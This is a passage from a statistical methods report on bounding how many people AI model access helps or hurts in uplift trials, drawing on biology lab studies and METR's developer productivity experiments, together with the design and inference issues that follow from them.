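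Adding background information about each job seeker narrowed the ranges only somewhat, and Kallus describes these covariates as "somewhat uninformative". But it raised all three lower limits on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so each change must have left some people without work who would otherwise have found it. In each case, the lower limit on the share helped rose by the same amount as the lower limit on the share harmed.

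Kallus used simple linear models to predict who would benefit, and the models may well have been wrong about many people. In a large randomized trial, such mistakes make the bounds wider than necessary but don't make them false. Identifying the people who were hurt is harder. Kallus suggests starting with groups whose average effect is negative or zero, though some people in those groups may have benefited and some people in other groups may have been hurt.

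## Assumptions and designs that narrow the bounds further

Covariates barely narrowed the cell-culture range because they revealed little about how the same person would do in both arms. To narrow it further, researchers can assume something about how each person's two results are related, or try to observe each person both with and without the model.

Different assumptions give the following results for cell culture in the Active Site trial, where 68.8% of people succeeded with access and 55.3% without it. As before, the figures treat those two rates as exact.

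| Assumption about each person's two results | Share helped | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% to 44.7% | 0% to 31.2% |
| Not negatively related | 13.6% to 30.8% | 0% to 17.2% |
| Independent | 30.8% | 17.2% |
| Monotonicity (access hurts nobody) | 13.6% | 0% |

Assuming either independence or monotonicity narrows the range to a single number, but the two numbers differ by more than a factor of two. The trial's results fit both assumptions equally well, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside those results.

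### Non-negative dependence

The mildest of these assumptions, positive quadrant dependence, is that people who would succeed without access are at least as likely as everyone else to succeed with it. *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (Kim, 2018) illustrates it with two equally motivated workers and a job-training program. The worker who is likely to earn more if both take the program is also likely to earn more if neither does.

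In cell culture, 55.3% of people would succeed without access. If at least 68.8% of those people would also succeed with it, then at least 0.553 × 0.688, or 38.0%, of all participants would succeed either way. That leaves at most 68.8% − 38.0% = 30.8% who would succeed only with access. In general, the upper limit becomes p1 × (1 − p0). The lower limit does not change, because it is reached when everyone who would succeed without access would also succeed with it, which is already a positive relationship.

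The assumption is believable when the same traits affect performance in both arms, as nonverbal reasoning and regular attendance appear to have done in cell culture.

The assumption is false only if the people who could manage alone would do worse with the model than the people who couldn't, which seems unlikely for most laboratory tasks. It can hold even when the model helps weak participants more than strong ones.

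Researchers can also apply the assumption within groups defined by covariates. In the earlier pre-test example, grouping people by their pre-test result gave a range of 20% to 30%. If results are not negatively related within either group, the upper limit falls to 27%.

### Independence

If a person's result with access is independent of their result without it, the share helped is exactly p1 × (1 − p0), or 30.8%.

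This would be right if everyone had the same chance of success and luck alone decided who succeeded. That's hard to believe, because the reasoning scores show that people differ in ability. If results were independent only among people with the same reasoning score, the share helped would be about 29%, on the same rough modeling assumptions as in the previous section. Other lasting differences between people, such as manual skill and persistence, would presumably lower it further.

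The 30.8% figure makes more sense as a ceiling than as an estimate. Each 0.1 of correlation between the two results lowers the share helped by 2.3 percentage points. The share is 19.3% at a correlation of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 13.6% at about 0.75.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity sets the share hurt to zero, so the share helped equals the average effect, 13.6%.

The lower limit is also 13.6% with no assumption, so a researcher needs monotonicity only to claim that the models helped *no more* than 13.6% of people. Assuming monotonicity calls for some caution in a safety evaluation, because it gives the least worrying number that the data allow.

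The argument for this assumption is that people in the access arm keep the internet and can ignore the model, so they can do anything a control participant can do. They also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which gave them time to recover from a bad suggestion. Their belief that the models were helping them declined between week 2 and week 8, which suggests they noticed the models' limits. Over the same period, control participants became more convinced that a model would have helped.

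But being free to ignore the model protects people only if they can tell when it is making things worse. A study by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests that even experts can't always tell. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of 246 programming tasks. When the tools were allowed, developers could use them as much or as little as they liked. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

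Becker and colleagues found a slowdown even though, as they point out, one might expect developers to stop using a tool that they saw was slowing them down. They think over-optimism probably led developers to keep using it. Several developers also said that being in an experiment made them overuse AI. Sampling error aside, an average slowdown means that AI lengthened at least some tasks, so monotonicity failed in that setting. The tools are now very out of date, and the trial measured time rather than success, but a slowdown can cause failure when a trial has a deadline.

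The Active Site participants with model access may also have lost some of the benefit of searching the web. They ran fewer internet searches than the control arm, so the models partly replaced the web instead of adding to it.

The trial could refute monotonicity, because if access hurts nobody, the true success rate can't be lower with access on any task or in any group of participants. The observed rate was lower with access for molecular cloning and for the three core tasks together, but chance easily explains both differences. The access arm lagged on only one intermediate step, the last step of molecular cloning. These results don't contradict monotonicity, but they are only weak evidence for it, since the access arm can do better overall even when access hurts some people. In cell culture, the models could have hurt 10% of people and helped 23.6%, and the access arm would still have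 come out ahead.

### Wrong advice in the Active Site transcripts

More direct evidence of bad advice comes from a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. They went through the access arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the results in November 2026, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

Rodriguez and colleagues looked at molecular cloning, which began with a step that needed no laboratory skill. Participants had to choose the right components from a list and a method for combining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of those 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right. The researchers therefore checked what people used in their final attempt.

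| Access arm, final attempt at molecular cloning | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable approach but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This suggests harm, because someone who trusts a confident wrong answer may stop looking for the right one.

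Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 41% succeeded. If the 31 people with an unworkable approach had been corrected and had then succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have succeeded. That is an estimate of what better models might have achieved. These results don't prove that the model did harm, because the relevant comparison is with using the internet, and they don't show whether those 31 people would have found a workable approach by searching the web.

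Most of the 27 people who used the wrong components probably wouldn't have succeeded without the models either. Only 18.4% of the control arm succeeded, which corresponds to about 14 people in an arm of 77. Even if all 14 were among the 27, the other 13 would still have failed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong components might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway.

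Comparing mistakes between the arms would be more informative. Hong and colleagues found that both arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used coding that turned out to be too generous. If careful recoding of both arms showed that wrong components were 10 percentage points more common with the models, the models would have led at least 10% of people into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Some of those people would still have failed for other reasons.

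A model can also mislead someone at one step and help them at another. For example, a participant might save a week because the model explains cell culture clearly, then lose a week to the wrong components. Yan and colleagues construct a population in which a treatment's direct effect harms half the people and its indirect effect harms the other half. In each half, the other effect cancels the harm, so nobody ends up worse off.

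So the transcripts make monotonicity doubtful for mid-2025 models, but they don't prove it was false. It may be a better approximation for newer models, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Someone who doubts monotonicity can cap the share hurt instead of setting it to zero. If access hurt at most 5% of people at cell culture, it helped between 13.6% and 18.6%. With a cap of 10%, the upper limit is 23.6%. The cap still needs a justification, but it's easier to argue about than a claim that harm never happens.

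### Rank preservation for scores

When outcomes are scores, researchers sometimes assume rank preservation, meaning that participants would rank in the same order with the model as without it. They then sort each arm's scores from lowest to highest and match them by position. Under this assumption, the difference between two matched scores is the gain for the person at that rank.

This gives the same answer as monotonicity for pass-or-fail tasks where access raises the success rate, but the two differ for scores. The results below are for the earlier rubric, which ran from 0 to 3.

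| Assumption | Share who gain | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 80% | 0% to 50% |
| Monotonicity (nobody loses points) | 20% to 50% | 0% |
| Rank preservation | 50% | 0% |

Under monotonicity, at most 50% of people can gain, because the average gain is half a point, or 50 points per 100 people, and everyone who gains must gain at least one point. Rank preservation reaches this limit, with 20 of every 100 people going from 0 to 1, 20 from 1 to 2, and 10 from 2 to 3.

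Non-negative dependence was very useful for cell culture, but it helps much less here. Kim finds that for continuous scores, it doesn't narrow the limits on the share of people who gain. Suppose 100 people would score 1 to 100 without access, and divide them into ten groups of ten neighboring scores. With access, the top person in each group falls to the bottom of the group and the other nine gain a point each. The overall list of scores hasn't changed, and the correlation between scores with and without access is 0.99, yet 90% of people gained. Even when people who score high without access tend to score high with it, many can still move up slightly, and with a margin of zero, any gain counts.

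Rank preservation is a very demanding assumption because it rules out any change in a person's rank between working with and without the model. Kim describes assumptions about each person's rank as strong and often hard to justify from theory. A weaker version, rank similarity, allows random variation around a person's usual rank, but then matching scores by rank no longer gives each person's actual gain.

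Rank preservation can hold even if a model helps weaker people most, since they may catch up with stronger people without overtaking them. The bigger threat to the assumption is that getting good answers out of a model is a separate skill. A mediocre biologist who asks good questions and checks the answers might overtake a better one who doesn't. In the earlier example, Gita went from last place to first, while Hugo and Ines lost points. If we had assumed rank preservation, we would have wrongly concluded that all three gained.

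Researchers can partly check rank preservation with pretreatment covariates. If people keep their ranks, those with more experience should rank about as high in one arm as in the other. The slight reversal for prior biology experience in the Active Site trial could easily be chance, but a clear reversal in a larger trial would be evidence against the assumption.

### Crossover trials

All these assumptions are needed because each participant is observed either with the model or without it, but not both. A crossover trial tries to observe both outcomes by having each participant work once with the model and once without it, in random order. If the two attempts matched the person's two potential outcomes, the share of participants who succeeded only with the model would be the share it helped.

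The main obstacle is that participants learn from their first attempt. Suppose the model makes no difference, but everyone fails the first time and passes the second. The half who get the model second fail without it and pass with it, so they appear to have been helped, while the other half appear to have been hurt. The estimated average effect is correctly zero, because random order balances practice between the two conditions. But the apparent share helped is 50%, even though the model helped no one.

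Carry-over, where the effect of the first condition lasts into the second, causes a different error. Someone who learns a technique from the model still knows it after losing access, so they may now succeed without the model when they otherwise would have failed. They then look like someone who would succeed either way, even though the model helped them. Drug researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body before starting the second treatment, but uplift trials have no equivalent way to remove what a participant has learned, such as how to keep cells alive.

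Giving people a different task in each condition reduces carry-over, but the tasks may not be equally hard. If everyone passes task A and fails task B whatever tools they have, the people who did A with the model will look helped. As with order, assigning the tasks at random corrects the average effect but not the count of people helped. If success depends partly on luck, a single attempt in each condition can't separate luck from the model's help, even when the tasks are equally hard.

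The first period of a crossover trial is an ordinary two-arm trial with no carry-over, so researchers can compute bounds from it and check whether the crossover count falls inside them. The design seems best suited to short question sets, where people can do many similar items in each condition. It is a poor fit for eight weeks of laboratory work by novices, because they would have gained too much experience by the second period.

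### Randomizing tasks within a person

METR's developer study used many tasks per person. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real pieces of work on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. Each task took about two hours.

Every developer worked in both conditions, so Becker and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each one. Some developers seem to have been faster with AI, even though developers were slower on average. With only about 15 tasks per person, part of that variation must be chance. But with enough tasks per person, researchers could measure the share of developers whom AI speeds up on average without assuming anything about joint distributions.

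They still couldn't measure the share of *tasks* that AI speeds up. Each task was done once, either with AI or without it, so its time under the other condition is unknown. The same bounds that applied to people therefore apply to tasks.

Developers forecast how long each task would take before the coin flip, and the tasks with AI allowed happened to have slightly longer forecasts. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which falls to 19% after adjusting for the forecasts. Such a large correction for a chance imbalance shows the value of recording a good pretreatment covariate for every task.

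Task order and learning could also affect the results. Developers knew which tasks allowed AI and chose the order themselves, so they might have saved the tasks without AI for when they had more energy. None reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI gave a similar slowdown, so a brief period of getting used to the tools doesn't explain the result. Over a longer period, relying on AI could weaken people's unaided skills. This carry-over would make AI look more helpful because people would do worse without it.

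*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 and ran into a more basic problem. The follow-up included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

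METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was banned. The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so an estimate of the share helped based on the remaining tasks would tend to be too low.

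With newer tools, some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. Others chose different kinds of work because they had AI. In its May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes uplift on people's old tasks, uplift on their new tasks and uplift in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ substantially when people switch tasks.

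Giving everyone the same task removes that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But each participant used only one model, so the pilot can again only bound the share of people who did better because they had the newer one.

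## Sampling error, dropout and small trials

Most of the ranges so far treat a trial's success rates as exact, but the rates are estimates, so sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the share of people helped. Sampling error shrinks as a trial grows, unlike the uncertainty that comes from never seeing a person's result both with and without the model.

### Confidence limits for cell culture

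For cell culture in the Active Site trial, the estimated share helped is between 13.6% and 44.7%. The lower limit is the average effect, for which Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 28.1 points. A share can't be negative, so the lower limit could be as low as 0%. The upper limit is the failure rate without access, which was 34 of 76 people. Its 95% Wilson interval (a standard formula for proportions) runs from 34% to 56%. Allowing for sampling error, the share helped could be anywhere from 0% to about 56%.

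Larger trials with the same success rates would give roughly these intervals:

| People per arm | 95% confidence interval for the share helped |
|---|---|
| About 76 (the actual trial) | 0% to 56% |
| 300 | 6% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% to 48% |
| 10,000 | 12% to 46% |
| No sampling error | 14% to 45% |

Increasing each arm from 76 to 300 people narrows the range by about 12 points, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 narrows it by only about five. By then, nearly all the remaining width comes from not knowing how each person would have done in the other arm, so the money would be better spent on a good pre-test.

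The 5.2% upper limit for the three core tasks changes more in relative terms. It comes from four successes among 77 people, and the Wilson interval for that success rate extends to 12.6%. That upper end is still below the 15% minimum that the forecasters' predictions implied.

### Covering the whole range or the true value

A 95% confidence interval for the share helped can be designed to have a 95% chance of containing either the whole range between the lower and upper bounds or just the true share, which lies somewhere in that range. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) introduced the second kind and showed that it is narrower.

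A 95% confidence interval for the whole range can miss either end of it, so the usual method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each. Imbens and Manski's interval only has to cover the true value, which can't be near both ends of a wide range at once. If the true value is close to the upper limit, an error at the lower end is very unlikely to exclude it. They therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end, which means extending the estimated range by 1.64 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96.

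For cell culture, this gives an interval of about 1% to 54%. I wouldn't read much into the lower end being above zero, because it depends on an approximate formula. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059, which doesn't quite rule out zero at the 5% level.

The argument fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. The simple method can even give a shorter interval when the data only place a quantity within a range than when they determine it exactly. Imbens and Manski fix this by raising the multiplier from 1.64 to 1.96 as the range shrinks to a point. The adjustment is usually small. By my calculation, the multiplier is only 1.68 when the range is one standard error wide, and the cell-culture range is about four standard errors wide.

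Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result depends on an unstated assumption that the estimate of the range's width is unusually precise. He proposed an alternative interval for when that assumption fails.

When outcomes are scored, the analyst also chooses the threshold that a gain must exceed to count. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla derive error margins that hold for every threshold at once, so they remain valid even if the analyst picks the most striking result. But such margins are wide in small trials. With 76 people per arm, a standard inequality of this kind gives an error of up to 34 points at each end, and reducing that to ten points takes almost 900 people per arm.

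### Why estimated ranges are too narrow

Suppose access makes no difference, the true success rate is 50%, and each arm has 76 people. The true bounds on the share helped are then 0% and 50%. In about half of such trials, the access arm will do better by chance, and the analyst will report a lower limit above zero. In the rest, the analyst will report zero, because a share can't be negative. No underestimates offset the overestimates, so the estimated lower limit averages 3.2%.

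The estimated upper limit, by contrast, tends to be too low. It is the smaller of two estimates, the success rate with access and the failure rate without it, and taking the smaller one tends to select an estimate that sampling error has pushed down. The estimated limit averages 46.8%, below the true value of 50%.

Splitting participants into groups makes both errors worse, because each group's success rates are noisier. Here are the average results if the groups have nothing to do with success:

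| Number of groups | People per arm in each group | Average estimated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 3.2% to 46.8% |
| 4 | 19 | 6.4% to 43.6% |
| 19 | 4 | 13.7% to 36.3% |

With 19 groups, the analyst would typically conclude that the model helped at least 13.7% of people, about the same minimum as in cell culture, even though it helped no one. The range would also be much too narrow, which the analyst might mistake for evidence that the covariates were informative.

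The bias is large only when a limit is close to switching from one formula to the other. If the true average effect in cell culture is 13.6 points, the bias in the ungrouped lower limit is only about 0.1 points. On the core tasks, by contrast, the estimated minimum for the share hurt would average about 1.5% even if both arms had the same true success rate of about 6%. The trial's estimate was 1.4%, so it is no evidence that the models hurt anyone.

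The simplest remedy is to use only a few groups and name them before seeing the results. Naming them in advance stops the analyst from searching for the split that gives the narrowest range, but the bias in the table arises even when the groups are fixed beforehand.

Sample splitting removes the bias that makes the limits too narrow. The analyst randomly divides the participants in half and uses the first half only to decide, for each group, whether to count the average effect or zero. The analyst then uses the second half to estimate the lower limit. A wrong decision makes this limit too low on average, never too high, because the correct limit is the larger of the two options. The same procedure applies to the upper limit, which is the smaller of the success rate with access and the failure rate without it. In the example where access does nothing, the estimates now average exactly 0% and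 50%.

*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2023) extends this idea to scores and to many covariates at once. The method uses the first half of the data to train a model that predicts the distribution of outcomes in each arm for people with given covariates. It then uses these predictions to choose a points system, which awards points for each possible outcome in each arm.

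For a lower limit on the share helped, a person's points with and without access must add up to at most 1 if access helped them and at most 0 otherwise. One permitted system gives +1 for a success with access and −1 for a success without it, so the total is 1 for someone helped, 0 for someone whose result doesn't change and −1 for someone hurt. Under any permitted system, the average total can't exceed the true share helped, however people's results with access are related to their results without it. The average total is easy to estimate from the second half because it needs only each arm's average points.

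A bad model therefore leads to a poor choice of points and a wide range, but the range is still valid. A good model gives the sharp bounds. The guarantee of validity requires knowing each participant's chance of assignment to the access arm, which researchers always know in a randomized trial. In a simulation by Ji and colleagues, plugging a wrong model's predictions directly into the formula for a related bound sometimes made that bound too tight, while their method's bound stayed conservative.

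Researchers can also try several models and report the tightest result if they widen the confidence limits to account for the search. Ji and colleagues do this with a bootstrap, which simulates how much the best of several estimates would vary by chance. Splitting the data reduces precision, but swapping the roles of the two halves can recover much of it. The confidence limits rely on a large-sample approximation, so the method isn't useful for a trial with ten people.

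### How many of the actual participants did access help?

Confidence intervals like those above treat the participants as a random sample from some larger population, which is a doubtful assumption for 153 volunteers recruited around Boston. Randomization inference applies only to the people in the trial. It treats each person's two potential outcomes as fixed, so only the assignment to arms is random.

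If access had no effect on anyone's success at cell culture, the same 95 people would have succeeded under any assignment, and the chance of at least 53 of them landing in the access arm is 5.9%. This is the p-value from Hong and colleagues' test. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) proves that many such tests remain valid if the treatment helped no one but hurt some people. A small p-value from one of these tests is therefore evidence that access helped at least one person, not just that it had some effect.

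We can also calculate how many successes we would have to remove from the access arm before chance could explain the result. If access helped one person in that arm, that person would have failed without it, so we compare 52 successes with 42, and the p-value rises to about 8%. If it helped two, we compare 51 with 42 and get about 11%. We can therefore be 90% confident that access helped at least two of the 77 people in the access arm, but at 95% confidence we can't rule out that it helped nobody. This method follows the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's 2001 work on attributable effects, meaning the number of outcomes in the treated group that the treatment caused.

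Caughey and colleagues extend the method to scores. To test whether access helped at most ten people, they assume that it helped the ten highest scorers in the access arm by an unlimited amount, then check whether the others still score higher than chance would explain. Their example compares 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who were not, treating exposure as if it were random. They are 90% confident that exposure increases chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and that the increase is five or more on the study's scale in at least nine. The 90% confidence covers the statements for every effect size at once, without a correction for making several.

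The method gives only a minimum, and it usually can't show that access helped more people than the access arm contains. For the actual participants, we can also calculate a maximum that involves no sampling error. Anyone helped at cell culture must be among the 53 people who succeeded with access or the 34 who failed without it, so the maximum is 87 of the 153 participants, or 57%. For the three core tasks, the same count gives a maximum of 75 people, or 49%. That maximum is much less useful than the earlier limit because the count doesn't use random assignment.

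### Trials of about ten people

Some trials that AI companies cite are far smaller than Active Site's. In Anthropic's 2025 acquisition-planning trial, groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, one group had only basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans.

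A trial with about ten people per arm can detect a large rise in the average score. If scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15 points within each arm, the 95% margin of error on the average effect is about 14 points. An observed rise of 30 points would then be convincing evidence of a benefit, with a lower confidence limit of about 16 points. Since nobody can gain more than 100 points, an average gain of 16 points would require at least 16% of people to have gained something.

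Such a trial gives much weaker evidence about how many people the model brought up to a pass mark. Suppose eight of ten people pass with the model and two of ten pass without it. The estimated share helped is 60% to 80%, but at 95% confidence, randomization inference shows only that access helped at least two of the ten people in the access arm. Even if nobody in an access arm of ten passes, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, and so could the share helped.

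A trial of this size can therefore rarely rule out that the model helped a substantial share of participants. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a wider set of evaluations. After them, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards are designed for, and it released the model with those safeguards.

A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory was smaller still. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day task with bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try a second time. The researchers tested the final samples to confirm that the procedure had worked.

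| Measure of success | With access | Without access | Estimated share helped | With 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% to 60% | 0% to 88% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20% to 40% | 0% to 77% |
| Confirmed product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% to 60% | 0% to 88% |

Once sampling error is taken into account, the first row is only weak evidence that the model helped. If access made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large, in the same direction, 26% of the time. For the other two rows the figure is 50%. With five people per arm, only a gap of four or more successes would be significant at the 5% level.

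Experts also helped participants who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people struggle, but it probably raised the success rates, and the rates don't describe novices working with only their assigned tools.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials like theirs should focus on describing how people use the model and where it misleads them. They do not claim to have measured the size of the benefit. In an earlier version of the setup, a model with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Five people are enough to discover a problem like that, but too few to estimate how common it is.

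They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, which would narrow the bounds too. I'm less convinced by their suggestion that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift trials. A company that wants to claim its model helps few people needs an estimate of how large that share could be, and it can't get one from a rich description of ten people.

### Dropout

In the Active Site trial, 13 people in the access arm and 12 in the control arm left early or missed too many sessions. Two of them in each arm had nevertheless succeeded at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues counted the other dropouts as failures. This is correct if success means completing the task within the trial, whether or not something like a student's summer job gets in the way. It may be wrong if the question is what people could do if they kept going, as a determined attacker might.

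For that second question, the results of 11 people in the access arm and ten in the control arm are missing, about one in seven overall. The cautious approach, which Imbens and Manski use as their main example, is to fill in the missing results in every possible way. If all 11 would have failed and all ten would have succeeded, the success rates would be 68.8% with access and 68.4% without, so the lower limit on the share helped falls from 13.6% to 0.4%, before any allowance for sampling error. The upper limit stays at 44.7%, because it already counts the ten missing control results as failures.

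Excluding dropouts gives a more impressive result. Among the 64 regular attenders in each arm, the share helped would be 17.2% to 37.5%. But access to the model may affect who stays, so attenders in the two arms may not be comparable. Similar dropout numbers are reassuring but don't rule this out, since the model could keep some people from giving up while frustrating others into leaving.

Lee bounds, which the method of Ji and colleagues can also estimate, deal with dropout by looking only at people who would stay in either arm. They usually assume that access affects staying in one direction only. Slightly fewer people stayed in the access arm, so here they would assume that access never causes anyone to stay. The average effect among people who would always stay is then between 16.4 and 17.7 points. Without the assumption, it could be anywhere from −3 to 45 points. The narrow range depends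 almost entirely on this assumption about why people leave, which exit interviews could help to check.

### When people don't follow their assignment

Four control participants admitted using AI tools, two of them only once. Another seven people in the control arm gave no answer.

If the AI turned all four from failures into successes, the true success rate without it would be 50.0% rather than 55.3%, and the range for the share helped would be 18.8% to 50.0%. If it turned all four from successes into failures, the range would be 8.3% to 39.5%. The seven people who gave no answer had withdrawn or lost contact with the researchers, so most of them probably failed. Secret help is therefore unlikely to have changed the number of successes among them much.

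If cheating helps control participants succeed, it generally makes both limits on the share helped too low. The lower limit is still valid, though cautious, but the upper limit may understate how many people the model could help, which is a dangerous error in a safety evaluation. A company that wants to show that its model helps few people should therefore take particular care to block AI tools in the control arm.

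Two of the 77 people in the access arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening a model. If they would also have left the control arm, they would have failed in either arm, and the upper limit on the share of people helped by access falls from 44.7% to 42.1%. Dividing the limits on that share by the fraction of the arm who used a model puts the share of users helped between 13.9% and 43.3%.

This adjustment works only if non-users had no contact with the model. Users' totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and someone who asked a single question may have received the answer they needed. Treating light users as non-users would wrongly assume that the model couldn't have helped them. Heavier use didn't clearly predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Even a clear relationship would be hard to interpret,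 because people may use the model more when it is working well or when they are stuck.

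## Which safety decisions depend on the share helped

A company deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know how many more people could cause harm with it. The average effect is often enough to estimate that, and it doesn't depend on how each person's result with the model relates to their result without it. The share helped matters in fewer cases, most importantly when people can choose when to rely on the model.

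### The case for using only the average effect

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a dangerous task, and 40% would succeed without access to a model and 60% with it. Giving them all access raises the number of successes from 400 to 600, however many people the model helped or hindered. An attack does the same damage whether or not the attacker needed the model.

The argument still works if a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose 20 people chosen at random from a large population each make one attempt, with a success rate of 1% without access and 3% with it. Using only these two success rates, we can calculate that the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 46%.

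A company also gains little from knowing that the model helps some people and hurts others if it can't tell them apart. A company can restrict access only by things it can observe, as Anthropic does when it limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organizations. To set such a rule, the company needs to know the average effect within each group of users. Dawid and Senn made the same kind of argument about patients.

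This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that people would use the model as the trial's participants did, that every success is equally harmful, and that access doesn't change how many people try.

### Succeeding by at least one route

Someone with access to a model can work with it or work as if they didn't have it. The people who would succeed by at least one of these routes are those who would succeed without access, plus those the model helps:

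share succeeding by at least one route = p0 + share helped

Adding p0 to both Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds gives the limits:

larger of p0 and p1 ≤ share succeeding by at least one route ≤ smaller of 1 and p0 + p1

If everyone with access to the model chose correctly between using it and working without it, the success rate would rise from p0 to the share of people who can succeed in at least one of those ways. The increase would equal the share helped. The average effect is smaller than the share helped if the model causes anyone to fail, but people who chose correctly would work without the model in those cases.

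For the Active Site trial, treating the observed success rates as exact, the limits are:

| Task | Average effect | Share succeeding by at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | +13.6 points | 68.8% to 100% |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 points | 18.4% to 34.0% |
| Virus production | +6.3 points | 18.2% to 30.0% |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 6.6% to 11.8% |

On the core tasks, the average effect was slightly negative, yet up to 11.8% of people might have succeeded in at least one condition, with the models or without them. That is nearly twice the success rate without access. At the lower limit, nobody who would have failed without the models succeeded with them. These figures rest on only nine successes across both arms, and sampling error could raise the upper limit to about 23%.

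Anything that narrows the range for the share helped also narrows the range for the share succeeding by at least one route, by the same amount. In the earlier example, the pre-test narrows this second range from 60–100% to 60–70%. For cell culture, assuming that people's two results are not negatively related lowers the upper limit from 100% to 86.1%.

### How well people would have to choose

Participants in the access arm of the Active Site trial already had both routes, since they could ignore the models and search the web. Their success rate shows what novices achieved when they chose for themselves. The share who could succeed by at least one route is higher than that rate only if the models hurt some people, who failed with access but would have succeeded without it. The upper limit of 11.8% on that share therefore describes people who choose much better than the participants did.

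People's choices can still affect the success rate even if they sometimes pick the wrong route. In Population A from the start of the report, the model helps 20% and hurts nobody, while in Population B it helps 50% and hurts 30%. The table shows the success rate by how often people pick the right route when the choice affects their result.

| How people choose | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
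| Never use the model | 40% | 40% |
| Always use the model | 60% | 60% |
| Right half of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Right three quarters of the time | 55% | 70% |
| Always right | 60% | 90% |

In Population A, people who judge correctly three quarters of the time whether to use the model do worse than people who always use it. In Population B, they do 10 points better. A trial can't distinguish the two populations, so it can't show whether good judgment about when to use the model would improve results.

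Whether people can choose well probably depends on how quickly they find out that something has gone wrong. Someone growing cells can see that a culture has died and try a different approach, but someone writing a plan may never learn that it contains a fatal error. METR's programmers, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But people may get better at choosing over months or years of use, and they can share what they learn about when a model's advice is unreliable.

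Trying both routes in turn requires less judgment but more time, and the extra time would also help someone without the model. If success at the core tasks were pure luck, with a 6.6% chance in each eight-week period, two periods without a model would give a 12.7% chance. That is higher than the 11.8% upper limit for trying once with the models and once without. Someone who tries both routes should therefore be compared with someone who tries twice without the model. The second route adds more when the obstacle would persist from one attempt to the next, such as a method the person can't understand without help.

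A company might also worry about the share helped because a model's mistakes may be temporary. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the errors in the Active Site transcripts. If a new model gave all the help of the old one and none of the harm, its average effect would equal the old model's share helped, and it would probably help some additional people too. A small average effect is therefore less reassuring if it comes from a lot of help offset by bad advice.

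### People who are newly able

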